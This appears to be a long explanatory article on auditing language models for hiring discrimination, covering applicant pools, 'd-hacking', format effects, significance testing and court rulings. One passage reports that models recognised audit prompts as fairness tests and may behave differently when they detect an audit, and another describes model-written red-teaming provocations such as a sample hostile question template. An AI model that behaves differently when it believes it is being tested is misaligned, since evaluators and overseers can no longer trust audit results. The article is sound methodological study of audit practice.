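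Saying that a model passes the four-fifths rule is therefore meaningless without specifying the applicant pool. Raghavan and Kim note that a model that selects groups equally in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Matching the demographics of real applicants is not enough, because a pool with the right share of women can still have the wrong mix of education and work history.

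For some tools, even the real applicant pool is unclear. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches the profiles on a job platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only people with suitable qualifications. A company that tests its own software can choose the pool that makes the software most likely to pass.

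A regulator could remove that choice by keeping a common set of test applicants. Raghavan and Kim doubt this would work, because a model that scores video interviews needs videos and one that scores questionnaires needs answers to those specific questions. The objection is weaker for language models, because most can process any résumé as text. The regulator would still need each employer's instructions and cut-off.

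### D-hacking

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) introduced the term discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, in *D-Hacking*. A company d-hacks when it tries different models or tests until one suggests little discrimination, although the result will not hold up in use. They modelled the term on p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps reanalysing data until something becomes statistically significant. A developer can d-hack unintentionally by trying several tests and trusting the most reassuring one.

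Repeated testing makes a pass more likely. A model with a one-in-five chance of passing any single test has about an 89 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to approve men and women at similar rates, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of about 20 percentage points, roughly twice that of any other model. On its best split, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender who reported only that split could have presented the model with the largest average gap as the fairest.

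The ranking also changed when the models were tested on a new population. On data from the county that contains Boston, a random forest model had the smallest gap, 1.0 point, and another model had a gap of 1.1. In a more rural area nearby, the random forest's gap grew to 5.9 points and the other model's to only 2.7. These were conventional prediction models, but there is more to vary when testing a language model, including the wording of every prompt, and each new test takes little effort.

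*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two abuses. A company can change which protected traits it analyses until a chosen measure looks good, or it can keep the traits and search for a measure that favours its model. An auditor who fixes the traits and the measure can still influence the result by choosing the prompts.

### Attackers, conversations and settings

Zollo and colleagues, including Black and Gillis, extended the idea of d-hacking to generative AI. Besides the résumé-summary experiment, they ran three case studies in which a reasonable change to the test altered the result.

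One experiment by Zollo and colleagues concerned red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers often use a language model to write the provocations. The researchers had seven models each write 1,000 question templates, such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?", and inserted "women" as the group. They sent the questions to four chatbots and counted the replies that exceeded a toxicity threshold. When the results for all seven models' questions were combined, Llama3-8B appeared to be the chatbot least protected against offensive replies about women. But on the questions written by Mistral-7B, it looked the best of the four. A developer who used only Mistral-7B would have had no reason to suspect a problem, so Zollo and colleagues recommend using several models to write the questions.

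Another case study tested whether results for single messages predict behaviour in a conversation. The researchers sent hostile questions about homosexual people either alone or after one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B seemed more discriminatory than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came alone, but consistently less so after other exchanges. Single-message tests can therefore rank chatbots wrongly for longer conversations. The experiment does not show what happens when a user gradually steers a conversation towards a topic, because the earlier exchanges were stock questions with generated answers.

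The last case study, which compared sexual content in pictures of women from four racial and ethnic groups, varied a setting that users can change. Raising this setting, the guidance scale in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Zollo and colleagues tried settings from 3 to 13 and used software to score the pictures. At 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were far higher than those for the other groups, which hardly changed. An auditor who tested only the lowest setting would have missed the disparity. The scoring software could have made different errors for different groups, but that alone would not easily explain why the gap appeared only at higher settings.

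All these models are now old, and their rankings no longer matter much. But anyone testing a newer model still has to choose the attacker, the conversation length and the settings.

### Rating and ranking charity appeals

Audits of language models in hiring have found bias both for and against women and minorities, sometimes in the same model. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that differences in how auditors pose the question can explain such disagreements. For example, a model may rate people one at a time or compare several at once, and an auditor who tries only one format may wrongly assume that the result holds for the model in general.

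Lukk tested fourteen models on 75 charity appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. He wrote the appeals based on patterns in real crowdfunding campaigns and used names to signal four racial groups and two genders. The models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in small sets and divided $10,000 among the people in each set.

In the ratings, Black names scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian names had smaller advantages. In the rankings, Asian names came 0.067 places behind White ones. Hispanic names were 0.044 places behind, which could have been chance, and there was no detectable gap for Black names. The reversal was therefore clear only for Asian names, and it was small, equivalent to losing one place in about every fifteen rankings.

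Rozado (2026), in the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, describes a similar effect of prompt format on gender disparities. When models compared two equally qualified candidates, they chose the one with a woman's name more often, but they assessed men and women more equally when given each résumé separately.

Lukk also compared transparent tests with disguised ones. In a transparent set, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model divided the money equally every time. In a disguised set, the people's circumstances differed too, and Lukk balanced the names across the circumstances to estimate the effect of race. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent tests and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate the disparities that models produce in more realistic conditions.

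That may be right, but the two figures are hard to compare. Each averages the size of the models' gaps regardless of direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Chance has plenty of room to create gaps when money is divided unequally and almost none when it is divided equally, so some of the increase may be noise. The racial gaps were also much smaller than the gap linked to why people needed help. People whose troubles had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose troubles came from their own choices.

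### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used twelve fictitious profiles in each field and presented each profile under 40 different names. They sent 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. A "yes" meant shortlisting the candidate in hiring, approving the application in lending and escalating the patient to urgent care in triage.

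The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic and Asian names versus White names, and women versus men, in each field and format. None remained significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, which they fixed before collecting any data, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants reversed between ratings and rankings. They found no reversal, but the margin of error was wide enough to include one of the size Lukk reported.

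The ratings showed hints of a small advantage for Black names (0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending). These figures are about half of Lukk's, and each would have been statistically significant if it had been the only test. In the yes-or-no format, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of job applications, and the gap between Black and White names was only 0.2 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues had found gaps of up to 3 points in newer models' yes-or-no answers, in favour of Black names. Differences between the models or between the pools may explain this. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used twelve hiring profiles, mostly at a temperature of zero. If few of the twelve were borderline for a model, changing the name could rarely change its answer.

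How much the null results prove depends on how small a gap each test could detect. The second column below gives the smallest gap each test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

| Test | Smallest detectable gap | Gap Lukk reported | Does the study exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
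| Ranking, hiring (enlarged sample) | 0.074 places | 0.067 places | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 places | 0.067 places | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 places | 0.067 places | No |

The original hiring rankings could have detected only a gap of about 0.25 places. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of applications to the first 150, and they disclosed this. The combined estimate was 0.008 places, close enough to zero that they could rule out a gap larger than 0.052. This does not rule out the penalty of 0.067 places that Lukk found for Asian names, because the enlarged test compared Black names with White ones, for which Lukk had found no ranking penalty.

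Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, which are about the size of the gaps in dispute, the estimates were close to the true values but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Finally, they ran Lukk's charity appeals on their own five models. Both gaps were in the direction he had reported, but both could have been due to chance. The reversal may be specific to those appeals, or it may depend partly on Lukk's rankings, which did not allow ties. The evidence so far does not justify assuming that changing the format reverses bias in hiring, or that it never does.

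### Listing order and recognisable tests

The order of the applications affected the rankings. The first one listed gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic gap in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that order matters more than race or gender, but its effect was at least comparable.

An auditor can cancel out this effect by placing each group in every position equally often. But if the employer's own software lists candidates alphabetically, an advantage for the first one could favour ethnic groups whose surnames tend to begin with early letters. An audit with balanced positions would miss that disparity, so the auditor should also test the order the employer uses.

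Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one application under four names from different racial groups, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of their open answers. When they had first received these requests, the models had ranked all four applicants equally every time.

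Lukk suggests that models divide money equally in transparent sets because they detect an audit, or because the sets resemble bias tests in their training data. He also allows that equal treatment may be correct when the appeals are the same. Vohra and Ravikiran's control partly supports this last explanation. In their sets, all the names came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models again gave equal ranks every time. But the models also called 89 per cent of these sets fairness or bias tests, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. In any case, ties between identical applications are weak evidence of how a model ranks people who differ.

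Varying the quality of the applications seems to disguise an audit. Only 2 per cent of open answers about these sets mentioned a fairness or bias test, and none did when the model had seen a single application, which is reassuring for correspondence audits that submit applications one at a time. In a multiple-choice version of the question, the figure for the disguised sets was 70 per cent. However, it was 74 per cent for similar sets with no demographic contrast, so the models were probably choosing the fairness-test option because it was listed.

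### Building a defensible pool

The best source for a prompt pool is a record of real use. An employer that already screens applicants with a model can rerun past applications with its own instructions, settings and cut-off. The auditor should leave the real differences between applicants in place when estimating disparate impact. The auditor can then change the names on the same applications to isolate the effect of a name, much as OpenAI did with real ChatGPT requests. Records of use leave out people who never applied, so the auditor also needs to know how the employer recruits.

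A company that sells one model to many employers cannot anticipate all their applicants. Black and colleagues propose that such vendors give customers a simple tool for testing the model on their own data. Before a system has any users, the auditor has to invent applicant profiles. These should include plenty of borderline cases as well as obviously strong and weak ones. The audit report should state the proportion of each, since the mix affects the disparate impact ratio.

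The pool should cover every format the employer plans to use. A model that passes when it rates applicants may still rank them unfairly, so the auditor should compare the formats on the same applications. Some format changes may matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap when models submitted their decisions through a software command instead of as text.

To test whether an audit could have found a disparity, the auditor can plant one in a copy of the results by lowering one group's scores by a known amount, then check whether the analysis recovers it. The planted gap should be the smallest that would matter in practice, because an audit that finds a large gap could still miss a small one.

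The auditor should also fix the pool, formats and settings before seeing any results, and report later additions separately. Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity did not result from chance or from how they measured it. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny. They suggest that companies register their plans in advance and record every test they run, including the ones they discard.

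A company can still try out tests privately before it registers a plan. For areas with an established regulator, Black and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator test models on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen. The regulator would have to replace that population regularly, because developers can gradually fit their models even to a hidden test.

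## Statistical significance when the auditor sets the sample size

Courts developed their tests of statistical significance for hiring cases, where the number of applicants limits the sample. An auditor can keep sampling a language model on the same prompts until almost any gap between groups becomes significant, so a significant result means less in an audit than in a hiring case.

### Two or three standard deviations

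The courts' usual standard comes from a case about grand juries, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). In Hidalgo County, Texas, 79.1 per cent of the population was Mexican-American. Over eleven years, officials summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. A random draw would have produced about 688. The U.S. Supreme Court measured the shortfall in standard deviations, which for a random draw are:

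standard deviation = √(number drawn × group's share × everyone else's share) = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that for such large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

*Castaneda* concerned intentional discrimination under the Constitution. A few months later, in *Hazelwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same calculation to teachers, but said it did not intend to require precise calculations of significance. For the county alone, the majority put the shortfall at less than two standard deviations. Justice Stevens's dissent reported a law clerk's estimate that chance would produce so large a disparity only about 5 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible if the clerk counted only shortfalls. Counting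 equally large surpluses as well raises the probability to about 8 per cent.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked in *Jones v. City of Boston* that "two or three" standard deviations is an awkward threshold, since every number above three is also above two. It found that most federal courts had settled on 1.96. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur 5 per cent of the time, a probability called the p-value.

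To compare the selection rates of two groups, an auditor can calculate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. z is the gap between the two rates, measured in standard deviations.

Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. One has 10 applicants of each sex and the other has 100. The table adds a third firm with 1,000.

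| Applicants per group | Men and women hired | Ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | 5.16 | below 0.000001 |

All three firms fail the four-fifths rule by the same amount, but only the largest has a statistically significant gap. Raghavan and Kim rightly treat the figures for 100 applicants as stronger evidence than those for 10, but at the same selection rates, the firm with 100 applicants would need about 145 of each sex to reach a z-score of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

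The formula relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when the numbers are small. A common rule is to use Fisher's exact test instead if the expected number of selections or rejections in either group, under equal treatment, is below about five. Fisher's test counts the possibilities directly. In the smallest firm, there are 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20 applicants. Every one of them includes either at least three men or at least three women, so a split at least as uneven as three to two was certain, and the p-value is 1.

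Fisher's test is also useful for large audits of rare harms. If a chatbot gives 3 harmful replies to 1,000 requests from women and 1 to 1,000 requests from men, the expected number of harmful replies is only 2 per group, and the p-value is about 0.62. At the same rates, 5,000 requests per group would give 15 harmful replies for women and 5 for men, with a p-value of about 0.04.

### Sampling without limit

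Suppose a model accepts 50 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women. The adverse-impact ratio is 0.98, which few people would consider alarming. The number of independent outputs per group at which such a gap reaches 1.96 standard deviations is:

outputs per group ≈ 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ gap)² = 2 × 0.495 × 0.505 × (1.96 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 19,200

Few employers receive that many applications for one job, but an auditor could generate the outputs in an afternoon. With about 1.9 million outputs per group, even a gap of a tenth of a point would be significant. An auditor who wanted to clear the model could stop at 1,000 per group, where the one-point gap gives a z of only 0.45.

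The required sample size also depends on how selective the model is. Raghavan and Kim note that detecting a difference between selection rates of 0.1 and 5.1 per cent takes less data than detecting one between 50 and 55 per cent. By the formula above, the second comparison needs roughly ten times as many outputs, although both gaps are five percentage points.

An auditor can also mislead by using the results so far to decide when to stop sampling. Suppose a model treats two groups equally, and the auditor tests for a gap after every 1,000 outputs per group, stopping at the first significant result. Over ten checks, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. An auditor who never stopped checking would be certain to find a significant gap eventually. Fixing the sample size in advance prevents this, but a significant gap may still be too small to matter.

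### What chance means at temperature zero

A significance test compares a gap with what chance would produce, so the auditor has to know what makes the results vary by chance. Token sampling is one source of randomness when the model's temperature is above zero. Setting the temperature to zero removes that source, although providers' servers can still introduce small variations.

Suppose an auditor runs 500 résumés at temperature zero under two sets of names, and the model accepts 260 under one and 250 under the other. Running them all again should give the same totals, so a significance test cannot make the two-percentage-point gap on those 1,000 prompts any more certain.

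Chance matters again when the auditor wants to generalise, because another batch of résumés or names might have produced a different gap. The p-value shows how often the choice of résumés and names would produce a gap at least this large if group membership had no systematic effect. This interpretation requires the auditor to have drawn them at random, or nearly so, from a larger pool. If the auditor wrote fifty prompts that seemed interesting, it is hard to say what the p-value measures. An employer that reruns all of last year's applications can describe that year's results without a test, but needs one to predict next year's.

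### Repeated outputs are not independent

The formula for z assumes that outcomes are independent. Replies to the same prompt violate that assumption, because nearly every run will give a yes to a strong résumé and a no to a weak one.

Imagine an audit with 100 résumés from men, a different 100 from women, and 100 replies to each. The model accepts the men in 52 per cent of replies and the women in 48 per cent. Treating the 10,000 replies per group as independent gives a z of 5.7, but a standard correction for repeated measurements shows how much less they are worth:

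effective sample = number of outputs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ (rho) measures how alike those replies are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 when they are identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 replies count as about 198 independent ones, and z falls to 0.8. At temperature zero ρ is 1, so they count as 100. More replies per prompt give a better estimate of how the model treats the résumés in the audit, but the auditor needs more résumés to learn how it treats others.

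Boston's police department raised a similar objection in *Jones*. The officers had pooled eight years of drug tests. The gap was 7.14 standard deviations in the pooled data, but it was statistically significant in only three of the individual years. The department replied that the results were not independent because it had tested many of the same people year after year. The First Circuit did not decide whether this mattered, because the department's only support was one vague sentence in an expert report. A defendant in a language model case could make the argument much more precisely by calculating ρ from the auditor's data.

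Some dependence is useful. Matched résumés cancel out differences in quality, and McNemar's test takes advantage of this by ignoring every pair in which both candidates receive the same answer. If b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's candidate gets a yes, and c is the number in which only the second group's does, then:

McNemar statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The square root of this statistic is comparable to z, so a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

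### Fourteen models and the four-fifths rule

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test on their 24,024 pairs of Black and White names for each model, and their results show how much pairing can matter. One recent model, Gemma-4-31B, accepted only the White candidate in 193 pairs and only the Black candidate in 354, a gap of 0.67 percentage points. McNemar's test gives the equivalent of a z of 6.8 for this gap, whereas a comparison of two separate groups would have given about 1.5, which is not significant.

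The four pairs from each job advertisement may get similar answers, so Gao and colleagues also used a cluster bootstrap. They redrew their 6,006 advertisements at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats and keeping each advertisement's four pairs together, and recalculated each gap every time. The middle 95 per cent of the results gave a range for each gap. They also ran a check that counted each advertisement's average difference as one observation. Neither method changed their main conclusions.

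The table gives the results for race. A positive gap favours White names, and a gap is significant if its range excludes zero. The ratios are calculated from the published gaps and rounded acceptance rates, assuming each rate covers both groups together.

| Model | Accepted | Gap (points) | 95% range | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 0.98 |
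| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | 1.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 0.99 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 0.98 |
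| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 0.98 |

Ten of the fourteen gaps are significant, although the two smallest are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. None comes close to failing the four-fifths rule. At its acceptance rate, Llama-3.1-8B would have needed a gap of about 9.3 points to fail, three times its actual gap. Passing is less reassuring for GPT-3.5-turbo. It rejected Black names roughly a quarter more often than White ones, but it accepted nearly everyone, so the ratio of its acceptance rates is still close to one.

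The gender results include one probable failure. Gao and colleagues made 48,048 comparisons between men and women for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no detectable gap. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024 that accepted only about a quarter of candidates, had the largest gap. Its acceptance rates work out at about 22 per cent for men and 28 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.79. The other twelve models had ratios above 0.95.

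Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap between groups is near zero. At temperature zero, a model that ignored names would give both candidates in every pair the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396, but the differences almost cancelled out, with 871 favouring the White name and 904 the Black one. This balance does not help a candidate whom the model would have accepted under another name. Some of the differences may have come from the providers' servers rather than the names, and Gao and colleagues do not report submitting identical profiles twice to check.

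The study reuses the same names across many advertisements, so a model's reaction to one unusual name could affect hundreds of pairs. Grouping the pairs by advertisement does not account for this, so the reported ranges may be too narrow if the question is how a model treats Black and White names in general. The study also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of candidates in the race test but 45 per cent in the gender test, though its race ratio would be about 0.99 or higher at either rate.

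Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause in training. The evidence for this is weak. The published race and gender gaps correlate at about 0.31 across thirteen models, and at about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Tens of thousands of pairs per model make each gap estimate precise, but the sample size for a claim about how models differ is the number of models, which is thirteen.

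### Courts disagree about small gaps

US courts disagree about whether a real but small gap is enough for a prima facie case. The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is the clearest ruling that it can be. The court held that plaintiffs with good evidence of statistical significance need not also prove practical significance.

The court acknowledged reasons to require practical as well as statistical significance. If a coin lands on tails 50.1 per cent of the time in a million flips, its difference from a fair coin is statistically significant but amounts to only one flip in a thousand. The Guidelines treat practical significance as relevant. Very small gaps are also unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and it may be hard to show that another practice would do better. But the judges knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, and they feared an unpredictable "know-it-when-you-see-it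 standard". They thought the size of a gap was not enough on its own, because the same percentage difference matters more when officers lose their jobs than when it affects one part of a promotion test.

Other courts have given more weight to the size of the disparity. In *Waisome v. Port Auth. of New York & New Jersey* (1991), a federal trial court in New York held that standard deviations alone could not measure the practical impact of a promotion exam. The appeals court found no disparate impact from a statistically significant gap because it was "of limited magnitude".

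*Apsley v. Boeing* (2012) was an age discrimination case. Boeing sold two facilities to Spirit AeroSystems and dismissed more than 10,000 workers. Spirit rehired 8,354 the next day, but it rehired a smaller share of the older workers than of the younger ones. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld judgment for the employers. Gutman concludes from the case that large-sample comparisons need practical significance (*Practical Significance Needed for Large Sample Comparisons*). The employment lawyers Maatman and Riley (2014) contrast the Tenth Circuit's view with *Jones*. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, sides with the courts that require practical significance.

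The argument in *Jones* is the better one for ordinary employment records, but part of it does not carry over to audits of language models. The First Circuit was confident that trivial gaps would seldom reach court because proving them takes large samples, which plaintiffs often cannot get but an auditor easily can. The court's other safeguard still applies. The employer can justify the practice, and the plaintiff must then prove, with equal statistical confidence, that an alternative would have a smaller impact. The judges also asked why an employer should keep a practice that serves no business need merely because it harms few people, which is a fair question about a language model too.

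The evidence in *Jones* came from 15,057 drug tests of real officers and cadets. A court might not accept 20,000 generated answers about invented applicants as proof of an impact on anyone, because they show how a model behaves but not who applied.

### Deciding in advance which gaps matter

An audit report can avoid much of this difficulty by giving a confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, as in the table above. For the hypothetical firms that hired 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 28 percentage points in women's favour to 48 in men's with 10 applicants of each sex. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 6 to 14 points in men's favour. The smallest firm's result is therefore compatible with a large bias in either direction, which a reader could not tell from the words "not significant".

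The auditor should also set the smallest gap that matters before collecting any outputs. If an employer screens 5,000 men and 5,000 women a year, a gap of one percentage point means about 50 fewer interviews for the disadvantaged group than under equal treatment. The employer and auditor can discuss whether that is tolerable for the job. The audit would then report a material gap only if the whole confidence interval lay above the minimum. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without leading the audit to report a trivial gap as material.

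To show that a model is acceptably even-handed, the auditor needs an equivalence test, because an ordinary test assumes there is no gap and may fail to reject that assumption only because the sample is small. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as the chosen minimum. The auditor has to reject that assumption in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. This amounts to checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the minimum gap in one group's favour and the same gap in the other's.

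If only gaps of at least one point count, the race results of Gao and colleagues fall into three groups. GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-5.1 have gaps that clearly exceed one point. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B are uncertain. The other nine models have 95 per cent ranges entirely within one point of zero, which is stricter than an equivalence test requires. Five of those nine significantly favour Black names, which shows that a gap can be statistically significant even when the data show it is small.

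Equivalence tests give auditors an incentive to collect enough data. Suppose a model accepts exactly half of each group, and the smallest gap that matters is two percentage points. An auditor comparing separate groups would need about 10,700 independent outputs per group for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence. Pairing can reduce that number considerably. An employer with 100 applicants per group could not rule out a ten-point gap, even if the model accepted both groups at the same rate.

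The First Circuit's objection still applies to the choice of minimum, because no formula determines whether a difference of one percentage point or three is too large. A company could choose a high minimum and declare its model fair. If it published the minimum and its reasons in advance, a regulator or court could at least dispute the choice. The minimum also has to suit the outcome. One percentage point may be reasonable for interviews, but for harmful chatbot replies, it would mean that rates of 1 and 9 in 1,000 count as equivalent.

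## Correcting for many comparisons

When there is no real gap, a test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. That rate is tolerable for a single test, but audits of language models seldom run only one. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across fields and question formats, with five models pooled. Testing each model separately would have made 180. A second outcome measure or a second set of prompts would double that number, and auditors would have to repeat every test for a new version of the model.

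If an auditor runs *m* independent tests and no gap is real, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^*m*

If an audit runs 36 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level on a model that treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84 per cent, and the average number of false alarms is 1.8. One or two significant gaps out of 36 are therefore about as many as chance alone would produce.

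Tests in a real audit are seldom independent. Comparisons of Black with White names and of Hispanic with White names use the same White results, so if those results are unusually favourable by chance, both comparisons can produce false alarms. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false alarm below 84 per cent, but the average number of false alarms is still 1.8.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

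To correct for this, the auditor first defines a family of tests, the set of comparisons over which to control the rate of false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level by the number of tests in the family:

Bonferroni limit = 0.05 ÷ *m*

Only p-values at or below that limit count as significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms in the family to 5 per cent or less, however the tests are related, but it misses many real gaps.

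The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged gaps that are false alarms, averaged over many audits. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit:

Benjamini-Hochberg limit = (rank ÷ *m*) × 0.05

The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively related ones.

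For example, an auditor compares a model's acceptance rates for men and women in eight jobs:

| Rank | p-value | Uncorrected (0.05) | Bonferroni (0.00625) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | Significant | Significant | 0.00625 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.015 | Significant | No | 0.0125 | Flagged |
| 3 | 0.018 | Significant | No | 0.01875 | Flagged |
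| 4 | 0.024 | Significant | No | 0.025 | Flagged |
| 5 | 0.041 | Significant | No | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | 0.20 | No | No | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.45 | No | No | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | 0.80 | No | No | 0.05 | No |

Five jobs have a significant gap without correction, compared with one under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the second-smallest p-value is above its own limit, but the auditor still flags that job because the fourth-smallest is within its limit.

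In the June 2026 hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the choice of correction changed the result for one of the fourteen models, Grok-4.1-fast. Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash both favoured Black names, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041. Neither gap is significant at the Bonferroni limit of 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit rises with a p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. Eight other models had much smaller p-values, so Grok ranks ninth and its gap is significant at the limit of 0.032. Gemini ranks tenth, with a limit of 0.036, so its gap is still not significant.

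### Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works

US courts have faced this problem in cases with far fewer tests. The main discrimination case is the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), in which older workers sued a maker of car glass. In March 2009 the company had dismissed about a hundred salaried employees from more than forty locations or divisions, largely letting individual directors choose whom to dismiss.

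The workers' expert, Michael Campion, compared dismissal rates above and below several ages and was prepared to testify that employees over 45, over 50 and over 55 had each been more likely to lose their jobs than younger ones. He did not use a Bonferroni correction. The company's expert, James Rosenberger, counted five age groups and set the significance threshold at 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, which made all of Campion's results statistically insignificant. Campion replied that he had tested only four groups, because too few people over 60 had been dismissed for a useful test.

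Campion also argued that corrections are for researchers who run a huge number of analyses hoping to find something, whereas he had tested a few ages at logical intervals. Nearly all his tests were significant, and he compared this to replicating a result in different samples. The comparison is weak because everyone over 55 is also over 45 and 50, so his tests partly counted the same dismissals.

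The trial judge excluded the evidence as "data-snooping, plain and simple". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that decision because the judge had applied "an incorrectly rigorous standard for reliability". Under the federal rules of evidence, an expert needs good grounds for a conclusion, and the judge should not exclude the conclusion merely because the method has a flaw. The appeals court said a missing correction may only reduce the weight of the evidence, although in some cases the flaw could be large enough to justify exclusion. It sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the right standard. *Karlo* did not hold that Campion's evidence was admissible, or that experts may ignore multiple testing.

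The opinion cites two earlier cases that treated correction differently. In *EEOC v. Autozone* (2006), a federal court in Tennessee found too little basis to call an expert's results unreliable because they lacked a Bonferroni correction. In *Erica P. John Fund v. Halliburton* (2015), a securities case, a Texas court applied the somewhat less strict Holm-Bonferroni correction because the expert had made so many comparisons. The Texas court cited an article warning that false findings are common with at least twenty to forty comparisons. An audit with 36 uncorrected tests is in that range, so its author could not easily rely on Campion's argument about a few logical intervals.

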